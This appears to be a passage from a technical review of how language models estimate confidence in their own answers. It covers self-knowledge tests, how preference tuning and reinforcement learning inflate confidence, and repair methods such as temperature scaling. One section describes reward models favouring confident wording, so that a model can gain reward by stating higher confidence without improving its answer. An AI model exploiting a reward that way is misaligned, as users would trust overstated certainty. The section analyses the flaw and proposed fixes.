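Neither version trained on GSM8K, so the gain there shows that more varied training helps on a new task. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave nearly every answer low confidence, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always giving 50%.

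A small number of graded answers from the new task can correct a predictor's overall level of confidence. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA. It matched the AUROC of a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself (0.896 vs. 0.895), but its ECE was higher (0.105 vs. 0.023). They then used 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, to fit a curve that maps the predictor's confidence to observed accuracy, which cut its ECE to 0.031.

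### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues say their predictor addresses a question about the model itself, since different models know different things. They add in a footnote that it might instead learn to answer "how hard is this question in general?" Some of their evidence fits either reading. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's predicted chance of answering correctly was 18%. It rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The increase is appropriate, but an outsider who read the article would also expect the model to do better.

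Kapoor and colleagues argue against the self-knowledge reading. They compare the task to predicting when a friend who dabbles in many languages will make a mistake, which doesn't require access to her mind. One way is to record how often she errs in each language, which requires recognizing the languages but not understanding them. Another is to learn the languages and check what she says.

One experiment replaced the model's answers in the training data with other, incorrect ones but kept the original grades, so the model could learn only which questions tend to go wrong. It still did about as well as the probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers, which suggests that checking the answer matters too. A model can also check another model's answers. Mistral 7B, for example, was better than Llama 2 7B at telling which of Llama's answers were right.

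This result doesn't rule out self-knowledge. Mistral is the more capable model, and an outsider who knows that the capital of Kazakhstan is Astana can mark "Almaty" wrong without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Mistral's better knowledge could outweigh any small advantage Llama has in judging its own answers.

A fair test of whether a model has privileged knowledge of itself compares it with an equally able outside model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) states the criterion for a different task, in which models had to report the temperature used to sample their text. A model with privileged access to its own state should do better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. When the task is predicting correctness, the outside model must also be about as good at answering the questions, or must not see the answer. Since models tend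 to fail on the same questions, the comparison should include a separate analysis of the questions that only one of them gets right.

### Tests against an equally able outsider

In an early test of this kind, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, each to predict which trivia questions it could answer. The models had the same architecture but different pretraining data. Each was slightly more confident than the other on the test questions that only it got right. On the 650 that only A got right, average confidence was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B.

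They then trained both models to predict A's record, and both to predict B's. B predicted its own record better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. But both models predicted A's record equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. The researchers called the results "mixed but encouraging".

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on two much larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better at grading both its own and Llama's, which the researchers attribute to its greater knowledge. When they could see only the questions, the two models predicted either one's success about equally well. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

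Their main figures for the question-only test are weak evidence for this. Llama predicted its own success correctly on 77.6% of questions, and the figure for Qwen was 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so it could have done about as well by always predicting success. The two scores may be close simply because neither model learned much about predicting success.

A model can learn to predict its own correctness better from many models' graded answers than from its own alone. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when trained only on its own answers. It also predicted Phi-3-mini's correctness better than a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini (0.876 versus 0.853), even though Phi-3-mini was absent from its training data. The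 shared predictor saw about eight times as many graded answers as each specialized one, which may account for part of its lead.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of this skill doesn't depend on which model gave the answer. They trained the shared predictor on the questions and chosen options, without the rest of each response. Removing the answering model's name lowered the predictor's AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

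Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes on the internal activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each model read a question, before it answered. Each probe used either a target model's own activations or another model's to predict whether the target would answer correctly. On full test sets, the target's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so a probe on another model's activations could do well by detecting whether that model would succeed.

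On the remaining questions, where exactly one of the two was right, the target's own activations were consistently more useful for facts than activations from other models. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage in AUROC, averaged over the models' layers, was between 0.015 and 0.034 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones. On math, activations from other models worked as well or better.

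The difference between facts and math makes sense, because whether a model can recall the capital of Kazakhstan depends on what that model retained from pretraining, while the difficulty of an equation depends mostly on the equation. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. If another model's activations reflect that model's chances of success, they are misleading on every question where the two models' results differ, which could account for part of the gap. Either way, activations must contain something specific to the model they come from.

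Models therefore have a little self-knowledge about facts, but an outsider could also learn most of what calibration tuning teaches them. The same may be true of behavior more generally. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their past behavior and then predicted their behavior in various tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their measured behavior, compared with 0.28 for a single outside model that read the same records.

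Developers can use one strong model to estimate the confidence of many others, including models whose weights are private, and can use the same approach to add a confidence classifier to a model trained by reinforcement learning. Because one model can estimate another's confidence, a well-calibrated score doesn't prove that a model has examined its own state.

### Where the target for stated confidence comes from

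A grade of "right" or "wrong" is enough to train a model's probability of "yes", but teaching a model by example to write "70%" requires examples that contain that figure. Researchers have obtained such figures by averaging the grades within groups of similar answers, though they form the groups in different ways.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems and set the target confidence for each answer to GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. They acknowledge that this can produce poor targets. GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low target even though GPT-3 was unlikely to get it wrong.

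They trained on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and tested on two other kinds. One was multiplication and division. The other had questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. In the table, calibration error is a version of ECE with equally large groups:

| Confidence | Brier score, many right answers | Calibration error | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error |
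|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, trained on type averages | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", trained on individual grades | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Token confidence, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on the questions with many right answers. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions, compared with 21% on the training problems, and the other methods gave confidence that was far too low. On multiplication and division, though, stated confidence was no better than giving the same number every time, and training on individual grades worked better.

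Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had learned only simple signs of difficulty. They fitted a statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier score was worse than GPT-3's on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127), but almost the same on questions with many right answers (0.297 against 0.290). So GPT-3 had learned more than these signs in at least one case. But a model that matched this training target perfectly would still have learned only how hard each type of question is.

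In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) finetune two sizes of Gemini 1.0, giving each answer its own target based on the model's self-evaluation. The model first scores how likely its answer is to be true, with a few examples in the prompt. They then adjust these scores using isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of answers with similar scores and never reverses their order. This step needs only 1,000 to 2,000 graded answers. A table converts the adjusted scores into phrases, so 0.9 becomes "highly likely" and 0.5 becomes "chances are about even". Finally, they finetune the model on its own answers with these phrases added.

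The finetuned models' phrases were well calibrated on new questions from the same datasets. The researchers compared three positions for the phrase and found that calibration error was lowest when the phrase came after the answer. They suggest that a phrase placed earlier changes which answer the model gives. For instance, a model that has already written "highly unlikely" might name a different city than it otherwise would have. A phrase at the end can't change the answer, and the model can take the finished answer into account when choosing the phrase.

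This method can't teach a model to doubt answers that its self-evaluation ranks too high. Isotonic regression can lower the confidence of every answer with a score of 0.95, but it can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones. Chaudhry and colleagues left out TruthfulQA because self-evaluation was poorly calibrated on that dataset and the adjustment didn't fix it well enough.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, instead use how much a model's sampled answers vary. They turn the answers to a question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and build a matrix of how similar each pair is. The matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1, show how the answers divide among distinct meanings, and their uncertainty score is

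$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If ten answers all mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 0. If seven mean "Astana" and the other three share an entirely different meaning, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3 and the score is 0.61. If the two meanings are partly similar, the score falls between 0 and 0.61, a difference that a simple count of matching answers would miss.

The researchers use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, to convert the score into the probability that the answer is wrong. They then use GRPO to train a LoRA that reasons about an answer and states its uncertainty. The reward is 1 minus the distance between the stated uncertainty and the target, with no extra reward for getting closer than 0.05. Because the target is a probability, the best policy is to match it. If the target were the outcome itself, 0 or 1, an unsquared distance would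 encourage the model to push its stated uncertainty toward the extremes.

They compared this with a reward based on the Brier score, which uses the individual grades. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions:

| Method | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
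| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration, but the Brier reward gave slightly better discrimination. The comparison on trivia isn't entirely even, because only the entropy method includes a recalibration step fitted to graded answers. Applying Platt scaling to the Brier-trained model's confidence could close much of the calibration gap without changing its AUROC.

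The GSM8K result is more impressive, since neither method trained on math. But it covers only one model and one new task, and an AUROC of 0.667 means the stated uncertainty separates right from wrong answers only moderately well. With such weak separation, a low ECE depends heavily on average confidence happening to be close to accuracy on that task.

Sampling also misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the model outputs the wrong answer "Almaty" ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, and the target is the same low uncertainty as for a fact the model reliably gets right. Grading each answer individually would mark "Almaty" wrong, which may be why the Brier reward discriminated slightly better on trivia.

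## Finetuning on human preferences, and repairing the confidence afterwards

Preference tuning uses comparisons instead of grades. An annotator records which of two answers they liked better, but not whether either was right or how sure the model was. This can produce overconfidence in two known ways. Training can push the probability of the preferred answer far above the share of people who preferred it, and the reward model can give higher scores to confident wording.

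### How a 60% preference becomes 98% confidence

DPO starts from a reference model, usually the SFT version, and trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let *m* be the amount by which training has raised the log of the ratio between the preferred answer's probability and the rejected answer's. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability, and β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.

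Suppose the reference model gives "Astana" and "Almaty" equal probability, and 60% of annotators prefer "Astana". The average loss is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(\beta m)-0.4\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

which is lowest when σ(β*m*) is 0.6, or when *m* is ln(1.5)/β. With β at 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities becomes 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, so the model now gives "Astana" 98%. If the majority is right on only 60% of such questions, the model is 38 percentage points too confident.

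For a share *s* of annotators who prefer answer A to answer B, the general result is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π is the tuned model's probability and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's. Starting from equal probabilities, the model's final probability for A is:

| Share who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
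|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.84 | over 0.99 |

The DPO loss is a logarithmic score, so it is a proper scoring rule. But as Xie and colleagues point out, it fits the probability that a person prefers the answer, which is different from the model's probability of writing it.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They show that RLHF has the same optimum as the formula above, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The reference model also adds bias. If it gives answer A a probability of 99% and 60% of people prefer B, the tuned model still gives A more than 98% when β is 1. Stopping training early reduces the problem but doesn't change the biased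 target. They propose a different penalty, which rewards varied output and has its optimum at the reward model's proportions. Used alone, it sometimes made Llama-2-7B write gibberish, so their practical version applies it only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. That version brought the tuned model closer to the reward model's preferences, but they didn't measure calibration.

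Collapse can go further in practice, because a preference dataset often has only one judgment per pair. For a model that memorizes the pairs, every winner is then preferred 100% of the time, and the loss keeps falling as *m* grows without limit. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and is still 0.31 after the probability ratio has grown 22,000-fold.

### From preferred answers to exam options

Preference pairs usually consist of whole responses, while most calibration tests measure the probability of one letter or a short answer. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose that the collapse carries over to these tests, so a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses also puts nearly all of it on one of the options A to D, whether or not that option is correct. The overconfidence they measure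 fits this explanation, but they don't vary the amount of collapse to see whether overconfidence changes with it.

Huang and colleagues come closer to such a test. They capped how far DPO can widen the margin between the two responses, using a cap that depends on the model's entropy, and trained Mistral-7B for several passes. On their 22,267 factual questions, the model made fewer errors with token confidence of at least 0.95 than after standard DPO. The largest reduction was 850 errors, or 35.3%. The growing margin therefore causes at least some confident errors. However, the cap is mostly inactive in training of ordinary length, so the result applies more to prolonged DPO than to DPO in general.

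Preference tuning may also make models worse at checking their own work. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that verified its solutions flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. Its accuracy had risen, so the remaining errors may have been harder to catch.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Preference-tuned models gave high scores far more uniformly than their SFT versions. The researchers suspected that the reward model was the cause, and tested this on RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response.

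The test adds a line such as "Confidence: 9" to a response and compares the rewards. High confidence scores were drawn at random from 7 to 10, and low ones from 0 to 3. When two copies of a response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, whether the response was good or bad. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models gave the worse response the higher reward much more often than without the scores. A DPO-tuned model, which can serve as a reward model by comparing its probabilities with the reference model's, had the same bias.

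This lets a model earn reward during reinforcement learning by raising its stated confidence, which takes one token and is easier than improving the answer. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections to PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, neither of which needs an answer key.

PPO-M changes the reward model. It continues training the model on responses with random confidence scores, using the loss

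$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(\text{better},\text{high})-R(\text{better},\text{low})\bigr)$$
$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(\text{worse},\text{low})-R(\text{worse},\text{high})\bigr)$$

where *R* is the reward. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on the response that people chose and low confidence on the one they rejected.

PPO-C keeps the old reward model and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence score from the text before computing a reward *r*, and then uses

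$$r+2\,(r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where *s* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and *r̄* is a running average of past rewards. For an answer one point better than average, stating full confidence earns an extra point and stating zero loses one. For an answer one point worse than average, it is the other way round.

Neither correction is a proper scoring rule. The PPO-C reward is linear in *s*, so the best policy is to state 100% for any answer expected to beat the average and 0% for any other. PPO-M has the same flaw, since its ideal reward model would reward high confidence whenever a response is more likely than not to be the better one. Both corrections push confidence in the right direction, but only the limits on training keep it from going to the extremes. Both corrections also treat a response that people like as if it were correct.

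The results for Llama3-8B, when it answered without reasoning first, were:

| Test | ECE, SFT | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C | AUROC, PPO | AUROC, PPO-M | AUROC, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.589 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 0.582 | 0.557 | 0.584 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.486 |
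| Professional exams | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.526 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.523 | 0.531 |
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.502 | 0.570 | 0.534 |

Both corrections lowered ECE on every test, with little change in accuracy. Discrimination was poor throughout, improving on some tests and worsening on others. The corrections mostly made the model less confident in all its answers.

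The table also contradicts the paper's statement that plain PPO increases ECE compared with SFT. For Llama3-8B, PPO reduced ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons, counting those where the model reasoned first. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, PPO raised the model's stated confidence in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points, though the SFT version was already close to certain. ECE usually fell because accuracy rose by more than confidence, which is the problem with ECE that Ma and colleagues warned about.

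Preference tuning can also be made uncertainty-aware without a separate reward model. Leng and colleagues added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss and continued training a DPO-tuned Mistral-7B. On GSM8K with reasoning, ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189 and AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718. Continued training with ordinary DPO on the same responses improved ECE only to 0.346 and AUROC only to 0.595. SciQ was an exception, where ordinary DPO reached an ECE of 0.015 when the model answered directly, compared with 0.097 for the new loss.

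*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds the preference pairs according to whether each claim is correct. The model writes a long answer with a confidence for each claim, and the researchers make a corrected copy with lower confidence on the false claims and higher confidence on the true ones. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected copy. Both versions make the same claims, so they differ only in confidence. The paper argues that GRPO with a Brier reward gives a noisier signal on long answers, because sampled answers differ in their claims as well as their confidence.

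### How much of the harm comes from preference tuning

An early study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that preference tuning did little damage to calibration. Zhu and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instruction data for three passes, then applied RLHF for three more. They measured token confidence on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU. Instruction tuning had already made calibration worse, but RLHF didn't significantly increase ECE further on any of the three, even when run for longer.

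In the Tülu 3 series, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled the number of confident errors compared with the SFT version. Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of Mistral-7B and also found that calibration worsened at the DPO stage.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues used PPO, while the clearest damage in other studies came from DPO. They also trained only a LoRA during RLHF, which may have changed the model very little. In their own instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA largely protected calibration, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 as training continued. Their starting model, finetuned on Alpaca, was also unusually badly calibrated. Alpaca's 52,000 examples are machine-written variations on 175 tasks, and full finetuning on them did more harm than finetuning on responses from volunteers. A model that is already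 overconfident has less room to get worse. GPT-4 also ranked the responses for the reward model, so the preferences may have been more consistent than those of a group of people.

The safest reading is that preference tuning can add overconfidence, and that the amount depends on the method and how much it changes the model. None of these studies changes one factor at a time, though Xie and colleagues compare DPO with other objectives on matched data.

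### Repairing a finished model

Developers often have access only to the preference-tuned version of a model, so they can't change how it was trained. Adjustments at answering time seem to help little. Huang and colleagues tried five, including cautious prompts, self-correction and an entropy threshold. The adjustments removed at most 8% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of correct answers.

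Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities directly. It divides the model's score for every option by one number, *T*, before turning the scores into probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they sum to 1:

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With *T* at 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose *T* using a set of questions with known answers. Because the same *T* applies to every question, it can't raise confidence on some and lower it on others.

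Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with further finetuning on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna and the DPO versions of Llama 3.1 (Tülu 3), Olmo 2 and Mistral. They describe Vicuna as trained by RLHF, but according to their appendix, its developers finetuned it on about 125,000 conversations shared by users, which is SFT. The evidence on preference-tuned models therefore comes from the other three.

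They trained on 3,000 questions mixed from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), going through them five times with LoRA and a low learning rate. They tested on 2,000 other questions from the same mix and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

The main method, calibration-aware finetuning (CFT), minimizes the cross-entropy of the correct letter. A second version, regularized CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the question text and adds a penalty for miscalibration. To compute the penalty, RCFT groups the training questions by the model's highest probability and measures the accuracy in each group. That accuracy becomes the target probability for the top option, and the remaining probability is divided among the other options in their existing order. The penalty is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and these targets, which RCFT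 recalculates during training.

This table gives the ECE of the model's top answer:

| Model | Questions | Original | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same sources | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.081 |
| Vicuna | Same sources | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.082 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
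| Olmo 2 | Same sources | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Mistral | Same sources | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.042 | 0.073 |

On questions from the same sources, CFT cut ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%. Accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. The models also kept most of what preference tuning had taught them. GPT-4 preferred their responses to the original models' 46% to 62% of the time.

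Despite its name, CFT is uncertainty-agnostic by the definition used here. It is ordinary SFT on one-letter answers, and Xiao and colleagues report that adding the calibration penalty made little difference. Its success fits the theory, because cross-entropy on a one-letter answer is a proper score for the model's confidence in that letter. The setting also favored CFT, because the original models got 37% to 57% of the test questions wrong, so the training set probably contained many confident mistakes to correct. Wang and colleagues found that SFT inflates confidence mainly on facts a model already knows.

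CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers measured calibration separately for each option, A to D, and averaged the results, temperature scaling was better than CFT for all four models on questions from the same sources. They also recalculated the table's measure, ECE, with 14 groups instead of ten, and CFT had the lower ECE in five of the eight comparisons. For Olmo 2 on ARC-Challenge, the result reversed, with temperature scaling's ECE falling from 0.116 to 0.027 and CFT's rising from 0.023 to 0.057. Regrouping the same predictions would rarely change ECE that much, so these figures may be unreliable. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether CFT helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

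### Is there an accuracy above which calibration is impossible?

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT with a theory of two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. Models below that threshold are in the *calibratable* regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it are in the *non-calibratable* regime and always have some calibration error. Xiao and colleagues place preference-tuned models in the calibratable regime and say that further finetuning for accuracy moves them out of it.

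The threshold can't be a general law. We can replace each of any model's predictions with the observed frequencies of the right answers wherever the model makes that prediction. If it assigns 95% to A on many questions and A is right on 80% of them, the new prediction for A is 80%. Over the whole population of questions, the new predictions are perfectly calibrated. Accuracy can't fall, because the new top option is the one most often right, and it rises if the old model favored A where B was right more often. Every model above the threshold therefore has a perfectly calibrated counterpart that is at least as accurate, which contradicts the definition of the threshold.

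The non-calibratable regime can exist only if something rules out this replacement. The network might be unable to represent the new predictions, training might fail to find them, or there might be too little data to estimate the frequencies. The paper partly acknowledges this by noting that the threshold depends on the architecture and the training method, and it leaves finding the threshold as an open problem. But two of its theorems assume that a model can represent any probability distribution, which makes the replacement always available.

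The experiments don't establish a threshold either. Xiao and colleagues varied λ, the weight of the calibration penalty in RCFT. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.896, 0.088 | 0.841, 0.154 | 0.834, 0.090 | 0.437, 0.018 |
| Vicuna | 0.832, 0.122 | 0.732, 0.162 | 0.602, 0.047 | 0.388, 0.105 |
| Olmo 2 | 0.885, 0.100 | 0.843, 0.177 | 0.851, 0.099 | 0.490, 0.004 |
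| Mistral | 0.909, 0.098 | 0.809, 0.132 | 0.830, 0.098 | 0.422, 0.037 |

A small penalty made calibration worse in all four models. At λ = 1, the setting used for RCFT, ECE was almost the same as with no penalty in three of the four, while accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower. Only Vicuna's ECE improved, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. With the penalty alone, the models got about a quarter of the questions right, as random guessing would, and had an ECE close to zero.

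Without the penalty, ECE was near the error rate in most of the models, as it is when plain SFT leads a model to memorize a small training set. Ordinary overconfidence could therefore explain these results without any threshold. It is unclear why RCFT was 15 to 19 points more accurate than CFT on questions from the same sources as the training data, but no more than 0.2 points better on ARC-Challenge. The model may have learned something specific to those sources, or some test questions may have closely resembled training questions.

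A more direct test would be to apply temperature scaling to the models trained with λ = 0. Scaling would leave their accuracy of 83% to 91% unchanged, so a large drop in ECE would show that the accuracy lost to the penalty was avoidable. The paper reports temperature scaling only for the original models.

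## Three training objectives on the same data

Studies of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning usually differ in their models, data and measures of confidence, so it is hard to tell how much the training objective itself matters. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie and colleagues at Amazon removed most of these differences by finetuning separate copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT, GRPO with a correctness-only reward, and DPO.

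### How the comparison worked

The study covers seven tasks. Four have a fixed list of answers: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), AG News (sorting news articles into four categories), CommonsenseQA, and HellaSwag (choosing among four continuations of a passage). The other three, GSM8K and TriviaQA with and without retrieved documents, require free-text answers. Each method ran for 1,600 training steps on data with 5,000 examples per task. SFT makes fewer than two passes over the data in that time, so the model has little opportunity to memorize it.

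On the fixed-answer tasks, the researchers used normalized token confidence, the probability of the chosen label divided by the combined probability of all the allowed labels. If "Sports" has probability 0.45, the other three categories share 0.05, and the rest goes to words that aren't on the list, the confidence in "Sports" is 0.9. On free text, they used self-evaluation confidence, the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Normalizing raised the untuned model's average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.806.

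For the fixed-answer tasks, the researchers used the datasets' own labels as training answers. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they sampled the model's own responses until they got a correct one. SFT on GSM8K's original solutions, which were written in a different style, lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

The data also included right and wrong answers from the model, each followed by the question of whether it was correct. SFT raised the probability of the true reply to that question, GRPO rewarded the true reply with 1 and the other with 0, and DPO treated the true reply as preferred. The DPO comparison is weaker on the GSM8K and TriviaQA questions themselves, because the rejected response there was an empty string, which teaches a model little about which solutions are correct.

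### What happened to calibration and discrimination

These are averages over the seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly best on both measures of confidence, but the paper's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" overstates the result. Both lowered ECE on all seven tasks, and only DPO lowered average AUROC. Nearly all of DPO's net drop comes from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Only about 6% of the answers there were wrong, so that figure is based on few errors.

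GRPO's average AUROC was stable, but it rose on all three free-text tasks, where the training had rewarded the model for judging answers, and fell on three of the four fixed-answer tasks, with the largest drop on AG News (from 0.750 to 0.700). *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss. Throughout GRPO training, test accuracy rose while discrimination based on token probabilities steadily worsened. The paper attributes this to GRPO overfitting easy examples and making both right and wrong answers more probable.

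Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence even though confidence is still too high. This explanation fits the fixed-answer tasks, where confidence was close to 1 before and after training. On BoolQ, for example, GRPO raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and lowered ECE by 2.9. The explanation doesn't fit TriviaQA without documents, where GRPO raised accuracy by only 0.2 points but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191. With DPO, ECE fell to 0.172 even though accuracy dropped by 0.9 points.

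### Why rewarding the right word gives all-or-nothing confidence

Take a set of answers that the model can't tell apart, of which a share *p* are correct. Asked whether such an answer is correct, the model replies "Yes" with probability *s*. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so its expected loss is lowest at *s* = *p*. If the reward is 1 for the right word and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is

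$$ps+(1-p)(1-s)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,s$$

This is a straight line in *s*, so the best value is at one end. The model should always reply "Yes" if *p* is above 0.5, where the line slopes up, and always "No" if *p* is below 0.5. It therefore gives the same confidence, 1, to answers that are right 51% of the time and answers that are right 99% of the time.

The two objectives also change the model differently during training. Let *z* be the log odds of "Yes". Gradient steps on cross-entropy change *z* in proportion to *p* − *s*, and steps on the expected reward change it in proportion to (2*p* − 1)*s*(1 − *s*). Suppose 60% of the answers are correct (*p* = 0.6) and the model replies "Yes" with probability *s* = 0.9. Cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence, because *p* − *s* is −0.3, while the reward slowly raises it further, because (2*p* − 1)*s*(1 − *s*) is +0.018.

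GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which in principle could stop this. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where training settles on questions with two possible answers, when GRPO samples two replies at a time. The probability of the better-rewarded reply is at least

$$1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

where β is the weight of the penalty and γ is how much more often that reply wins than loses, here 2*p* − 1. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.001. With that setting, the probability of "Yes" would be at least 0.95 when 51% of the answers are correct and at least 0.995 when 60% are. They sampled eight replies at a time, so the exact bound doesn't carry over, but "Yes" still has the advantage on average whenever *p* is above 0.5. The penalty is far too weak to matter.

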